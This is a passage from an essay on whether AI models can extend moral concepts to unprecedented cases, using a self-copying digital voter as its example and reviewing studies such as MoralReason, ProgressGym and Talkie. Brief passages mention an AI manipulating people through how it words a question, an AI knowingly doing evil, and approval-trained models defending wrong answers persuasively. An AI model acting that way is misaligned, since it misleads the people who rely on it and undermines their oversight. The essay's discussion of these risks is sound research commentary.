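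Lazar has a hypothesis about these differences, which his group has not yet tested. Pretraining text contains the views of very many people, and a base model can imitate any of them. Post-training strengthens one character, the helpful assistant. The resulting model may have coherent preferences on subjects close to its post-training data but draw on the conflicting views it learned in pretraining on other subjects. If so, developers should worry most about moral cases with no precedent, because post-training could do little to prepare the model for them directly.

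GLM-4.5's base model passed only 10.1% of the time, which gives the hypothesis some support. But the researchers calculated its preferences from the probabilities it gave to each answer, while the other models chose an answer. Exact ties are rare with probabilities, so even a tiny dip could make a sequence fail. The base model's win rates otherwise followed a steady trend about as closely as those of the best models, so its preferences may be more consistent than its score suggests.

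Ajayi and colleagues offer a different explanation. People disagree deeply about religion and personal freedom, and a model that learned from their writing may reproduce the disagreement. In that case the incoherence is borrowed too, because even a perfect imitator of a divided public would give inconsistent answers.

The study did not measure how much post-training covered each subject. It also had only one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species, so even the differences between subjects are uncertain. With more ladders, researchers could compare the two explanations by testing a model before and after post-training. If the incoherence comes from disagreement in the text, the base model should already be less coherent on religion than on life and species. If Lazar is right, most of that gap should appear during post-training, and training on religious questions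 should narrow it.

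## Moral cases with no precedent

A model has much less human judgment to borrow in an unprecedented moral case, because people have not settled on an answer and may not have worked out the main positions. When people disagree about religion, by contrast, a model can at least learn what each side thinks.

Suppose that digital minds exist, that they can be easily copied, like other software, and that one of them, Ada, has the right to vote. On election day, Ada makes a thousand copies of herself, which will run for an hour and then shut down permanently. Each copy remembers Ada's whole life, shares her opinions and asks for a ballot. Election officials have to apply "one person, one vote", but it isn't obvious whether that means one vote, 1,001 votes or something in between.

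### Rules that agree on every past election

Let b be the number of minds asking to vote and h the number of separate life histories behind them. One rule gives a vote to each mind, another gives a vote to each life history, and many more lie between them:

votes = w × b + (1 − w) × h

Here w can be any number from 0 to 1. In every past election, each voter had one mind and one life history, so b equalled h and w made no difference. Ada and her copies are 1,001 minds that share one life history, so the formula gives them 1 + 1,000w votes.

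| w | Votes for an ordinary person | Votes for Ada and her copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 501 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,001 |

If Ada's candidate is 600 votes behind when Ada votes only once, the copies change the winner whenever w is above 0.6. Records of past elections contain no information about w, however many we collect.

Past cases rule out some answers. Identical twins get one vote each, so "one person, one vote" can't mean one vote per genome. People who die a week after an election still had a full vote, so the officials can't discount the copies' votes just because the copies will soon be gone. But neither precedent helps us decide whether to count minds or life histories, because no two voters, even twins, have ever remembered living the same life.

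The reasons for one person, one vote don't settle the question either. Equal voting gives people equal influence, protects their interests and pools their judgments, and until now giving each person one vote has served all three aims. Equal influence is a reason not to let Ada multiply her vote. Protecting interests may be a reason to let her, since each copy might care about being shut down. Pooling judgments gives almost no reason to count the copies' votes separately. If 1,001 independent voters each pick the better candidate 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, but if the voters are all copies who vote alike, the majority is right only 55% of the time.

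A model trained on past elections would have the same problem. Every value of w fits the records equally well, so its answer would depend on which rule it learns most easily. A language model is also trained on philosophy and science fiction about duplicated people. It can repeat the opinions in them, but those opinions conflict, and the most common one may be common only because it makes the best stories.

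### How people extend a concept

Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, treats philosophy as a way of handling moral cases with no precedent. People start with intuitions and practices that cover familiar situations, much as training data does. They then apply general principles to unusual cases and adjust both the principles and their intuitions until the two fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

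We might start by giving every mind a vote, including each copy of Ada. But then a rich candidate could win by renting enough computers to run copies, which seems wrong, so we might give one vote to each life history instead. Under that rule, a copy that had lived apart from Ada for 30 years, with a different job and different friends, would have no vote. That also seems wrong, so perhaps a copy should earn a vote by living separately for long enough. We have a reason for each change, but this process gives us no way to decide whether "long enough" is a month or a decade.

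Carlsmith doubts that every such question has an objectively correct answer. People may still care a great deal about how someone extends their concepts, because the method is theirs. Carlsmith therefore wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, the kind people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to become capable of this eventually, but getting them to actually do it is harder. People may also differ in what they would endorse, and Carlsmith leaves open whose reflection should count.

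In Stuart Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution*, an AI running a company for its shareholders starts making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives the shareholders prototypes. The government bans the teddies and the company closes, but the shareholders now own rare companions that listen well and raise their owners' status online, as the AI had planned. Armstrong designed the story so that most readers would want more information before judging it.

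Armstrong thinks people usually extend their values to such cases without disastrous results, but that their verdicts may depend on which comparison occurs to them first. In Ada's case, someone who thinks first of identical twins may give every copy a vote, someone who thinks of ballot stuffing may count only one, and someone who thinks of tourists may turn the copies away because they are only visiting.

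Armstrong argues that a superintelligent AI would face such choices constantly. Even an ordinary plan has side effects, and an AI that could foresee them would have to decide which to allow. For example, a new employee might spend their salary on making the teddies at home. Armstrong concludes that such an AI must learn to extend moral values much as people do. A reader objected that an AI could know that people consider an act evil and do it anyway. That objection is about the AI's disposition, and better moral reasoning alone would not answer it.

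### Does morality fit together well enough?

In mathematics, truths fit together tightly, so a model that has learned some of them can work out others. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues that moral truth is less systematic, which is a reason to doubt that a model can extend moral judgment in the same way. If so, the most orderly extension of past verdicts may not be the right one.

Ada's case shows why this might be so. Equal influence and the protection of interests may both be good reasons for democracy, with no deeper principle that ranks them. When each voter had one mind and one life history, the two never conflicted over how many votes a voter should get. If so, a model that finds a neat formula for w might be imposing an order that the values lack.

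The argument doesn't show that extending moral concepts is hopeless. People extended "person" in voting law to women and the poor, and most now regard those changes as improvements. But advocates of those changes could point to something existing voters and excluded people had in common, such as having to obey the law. In Ada's case, everyone can agree on what the copies are like and still disagree about how to count them.

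Queloz's view also affects how we should interpret tests of models' moral consistency. Models' preferences are measurably incoherent. Some of that incoherence may be a fault, but some could reflect real conflicts between values, and training a model to be perfectly consistent would remove both kinds.

### Should smarter minds decide?

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) worries more about keeping today's morals than about changing them. The author, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. Bentham's Bulldog argues that nearly all past societies made terrible moral errors, so it would be suspicious if ours made none. Possible errors include ignoring the suffering of wild animals and, before long, of digital minds. An AI that locked in 21st-century moral beliefs could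 make such errors permanent.

The essay proposes that people eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and change their values in response. The AIs would first need to be aligned, coherent, good at philosophy and well tested on less important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog expects them to decide better than people because they could be more intelligent, more virtuous and much faster.

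Greater intelligence would help with parts of Ada's case. A more intelligent adviser could foresee that counting every copy would start a race to buy computers, or notice that a proposed rule conflicts with inheritance law. It might also be better at finding the moral fact about how much copies count, if there is one. But if the answer depends on how people choose to weigh equal influence against the interests of the copies, two equally intelligent advisers could agree on every consequence and still recommend different values of w.

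Bentham's Bulldog proposes that, if there are no moral facts, the AI decide like a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the share of people who would accept it after reflection. In the essay's example, 50% of humans end up with one theory of population ethics, 30% with another and 20% with a third. This would be a reasonable way to settle many disputes, but the result depends on who is counted. If only humans count, digital minds get no seats, but if every mind counts, Ada's copies give Ada's favourite theory a thousand extra supporters. The parliament can't settle how to count copies, because its seats depend on the answer.

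One of the essay's suggested routes to a handoff has the same gap. It would give political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. Bentham's Bulldog defends this as ordinary liberal practice, because the alternative is to exclude most of the beings affected. That is a strong reason to give Ada a vote but a weaker reason to give her 1,001, particularly if anyone with enough money can create voters who already agree with them.

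Ada's case also shows how a moral rule could become hard to reverse. The first rule on whether copies can vote also determines whether they can vote on changing it, so copies given the vote could block any proposal to exclude them. Such rules can change, as when parliaments elected only by men eventually gave women the vote. But those men had decades to change their minds, while a party that can add a thousand loyal voters in an hour could secure its position before anyone had time to reconsider.

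It is also hard to know when an AI has become good enough at moral reasoning to take over. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better than the best humans, and designing tests of philosophical skill. Both would be worth doing, but as with research proposals, the AI could lose marks for a correct conclusion that most experts rejected.

### Following instructions

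A more modest proposal, which Carlsmith favours as a first aim, is to build AIs that follow instructions and leave moral questions to people. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise the worst things it might do, such as killing people or lying about its motives. People also get many philosophical questions wrong without lasting harm, and an AI that is unsure can often ask.

Instructions contain the concepts that need extending. If the officials tell an AI to run the election on the principle of one person, one vote, it can't do so without deciding what to do about the copies. It can ask, but Carlsmith gives three reasons why asking may fail: the situation may be too complicated for people to understand, there may not be enough time, or the AI's explanation may determine the reply. Officials may answer differently if they hear about "a thousand people facing death within the hour"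 than if they hear about "one voter with a thousand ballots", although both descriptions fit.

Carlsmith's main example of the last problem is manipulation. An AI that can predict how someone will react to every possible wording still has to choose a wording, and any choice steers the person's reaction. The concept of manipulation is old, but whether it covers this case is unsettled.

Carlsmith also suggests that unclear cases often matter less, because the features that make them unclear may also make them less important. Someone who values life doesn't need to worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive. That doesn't help with Ada, because a thousand unclear cases can arrive at once and decide the election. Carlsmith expects some questions to have permanent consequences, and gives how to govern a world with advanced AI as a possible example.

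### Training a model on a moral theory

Developers could instead choose a moral theory and train a model to apply it everywhere. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tested whether such training carries over to new situations. They used two-option dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian (produce the most good), as a deontologist (fulfil duties and never do certain things) and as a virtue ethicist (act as a good person would), and its choices became the answer key. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will be able to. The utilitarian answer was to kill the soldier, and the other two were to refuse.

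An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. For each theory, they trained a copy of a four-billion-parameter model on 119 of these dilemmas and tested it on 50 others. Each copy earned 3 points for choosing its theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other, and earned up to 2 for using words associated with the theory.

| Theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
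|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The scores for the three theories always add up to 1, so they measure which theory the model's choices fit best relative to the others. A score of 0.964 doesn't mean the model chose the utilitarian action 96.4% of the time. The results in the table are somewhat optimistic because they are the best on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological model, for example, peaked halfway through and then got worse.

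Even so, the utilitarian result is good evidence that something carried over to dilemmas the model hadn't trained on. The model may have learned the theory, or a simpler habit such as choosing the more drastic action, which would often match the utilitarian answer when the theories disagree. But the test dilemmas were new only to the model. People have argued about mercy killing and wounded enemies for centuries, and Claude could draw on those arguments when it wrote the answer key.

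A model that had mastered a moral theory would still have trouble with Ada's case. A utilitarian has to know whether a thousand copies who feel the same disappointment count as a thousand disappointments or one. A deontologist who believes in giving each person an equal say has to know how many persons there are. The experiment also gives no evidence about which theory developers should choose.

### Can old text anticipate new morals?

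History offers a better test, because many once-unsettled moral questions now have widely accepted answers. A researcher could train a model only on text from before a moral change and see whether the model extends the older ideas in the direction people later took.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built a set of tests on this idea. They fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They trained another model on the preferences of these stand-ins, century by century, and measured how close its answers to moral questions came to those of later centuries.

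Some versions of the model followed each century's preferences, while others extrapolated the trend. For example, if approval of a practice fell from 80% in one century to 60% in the next, a linear extrapolation would give 40% for the century after.

| Training method | Best score when following | Best score when extrapolating |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 23.3 | 29.5 |
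| Direct training on preferences | 31.7 | 31.3 |

Extrapolation helped considerably with one training method and hurt slightly with the other, and the best overall score came from following without extrapolating. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models may not reflect past values very well. Llama 3 had already been trained on modern text before they fine-tuned it, so the "13th-century" model had indirect access to the answers.

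The scoring also counts any move towards later values as progress, so if people became crueller over a century, a model would gain points for predicting it.

Another test imitated a society that learns its values partly from AI by letting the AI's answers also influence the stand-ins for people. With direct training, the best extrapolating version scored 39.0 and simple following scored 36.7. But following scored 38.6 with reinforcement learning, so the test is weak evidence that extrapolation would prevent lock-in.

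Models trained from scratch on old text avoid the problem of modern knowledge, provided the developers keep later material out. The largest in wide use is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English books, newspapers and other documents published up to about 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie and GPT-5.5 complete sentences on 12 contested moral topics, including contraception, interracial marriage and married women taking paid work. Their completions took opposite sides on ten of the topics. For example, Talkie described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful" and justified hitting children who misbehave.

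This suggests that Talkie mostly repeats the moral judgments of its time. Its answers matched the majority view on five of eight questions from early Gallup polls, though the polls date from the mid-1930s to the 1960s. Morals have changed less overall than the ten disagreements suggest, because Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested topics, and four of the questions came from a list selected for large shifts in opinion. GPT-5.5 also often declined to take a side until the researchers required it to.

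Yakura and colleagues were studying how people today react to a voice from the past, not whether old text anticipates moral change. They asked Talkie for its verdicts without giving it new arguments or time to reflect. Some of their 240 participants challenged it, pointing out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups unequally. Reflective equilibrium is supposed to resolve that kind of conflict. Talkie's text evidently contained a principle that could have supported later verdicts, though knowing the outcome makes it easier for us to see which principle to follow.

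A direct test could give Talkie arguments on both sides of such a question and measure whether it moves towards the later verdict more often than away from it. Talkie's developers also released a model of the same design trained on modern web text, which would make a good comparison. But Talkie is worse than leading models at staying coherent in a long conversation, so a failure to reason its way to a new verdict might only reflect its small size.

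Several other models have earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compared how well they predict text from before and after their cutoffs, measured by the bits needed to encode each byte.

| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 |
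| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

All of them found later text harder to predict. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes Talkie's developers, who also measured how hard short descriptions of historical events were for the model to predict. The difficulty rose for events after the cutoff, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. These measurements don't separate the effect of new morals from that of new names, words and inventions. Comparing two sentences about the same event that differ only in their moral verdict would be more useful for the present question.

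A model that predicted every later change in moral opinion could still be wrong about morality, because later opinion may be wrong. Wars, wages and contraceptives also changed people's morals, so a model might fail to predict those changes because it couldn't foresee events rather than because it reasoned badly. Yakura and colleagues propose training two versions of a 1930 model on text up to 1950, with the Second World War removed from one version's text. They want to study how people respond to the two versions, but comparing the models could also help show which moral changes depended on the war.

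### Judging an answer without a key

Ada's case has no answer key because we can't measure w. If we counted the copies' votes, we could see who wins, how the copies feel and how many computers people buy for the next election, but people would still have to decide whether the election was fair. If a court eventually settles the question, later models can learn its ruling as they learn other human judgments, but that wouldn't prove the ruling right.

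Coherence is the easiest substitute to check. Checking for it would reveal a contradiction if a model's answers gave every copy a vote and also barred people from gaining influence by copying themselves. But one vote per mind and one vote per life history are both coherent, just as labels could consistently favour poems about the sun or poems about the sea. We can narrow the choice by asking related questions, such as whether all 1,001 minds should go to prison for a crime Ada committed the day before she was copied. Most of those questions are just as new, though, so the answers may be equally uncertain.

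Endorsement after reflection is closer to what Carlsmith wants. Researchers could give groups of people the arguments about Ada in different orders and with different opening comparisons, and see whether the groups reach the same verdict. They could run the same test on a model. Carlsmith recommends letting AIs reflect in a safely contained setting and studying the results. If the opening comparison determines the final verdict, reflection has had little effect.

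Agreement would be more encouraging, but people can share a prejudice that reflection doesn't remove. If an AI guides the discussion by supplying arguments, people's final endorsement may also partly reflect how persuasive it is, because models trained for human approval have become better at defending wrong answers.

Knowing when to defer is easier, since the model has to recognise only that the question is open and that the answer matters. In Ada's election, it could keep the copies' ballots separate and count the rest first. If her candidate trails by 1,200 votes, the copies' thousand votes can't change the result, and nobody needs to decide that day what the copies are owed. If her candidate trails by 600, the winner depends on w, and the model should hand the decision to a court or parliament.

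In a moral case with no precedent, a model has to detect when reasonable rules conflict. Its confidence may not reflect that conflict, as Canavan and colleagues found with political opinions. A better test might be to have the model extend a principle in several ways and check whether they all lead to the same action.

Deferring also has a downside when those affected can't wait. Sealing the ballots would preserve the copies' votes until a court rules, but the copies will be gone within the hour. If they ask the model to keep them running until the ruling, it has to decide how much weight to give their request.
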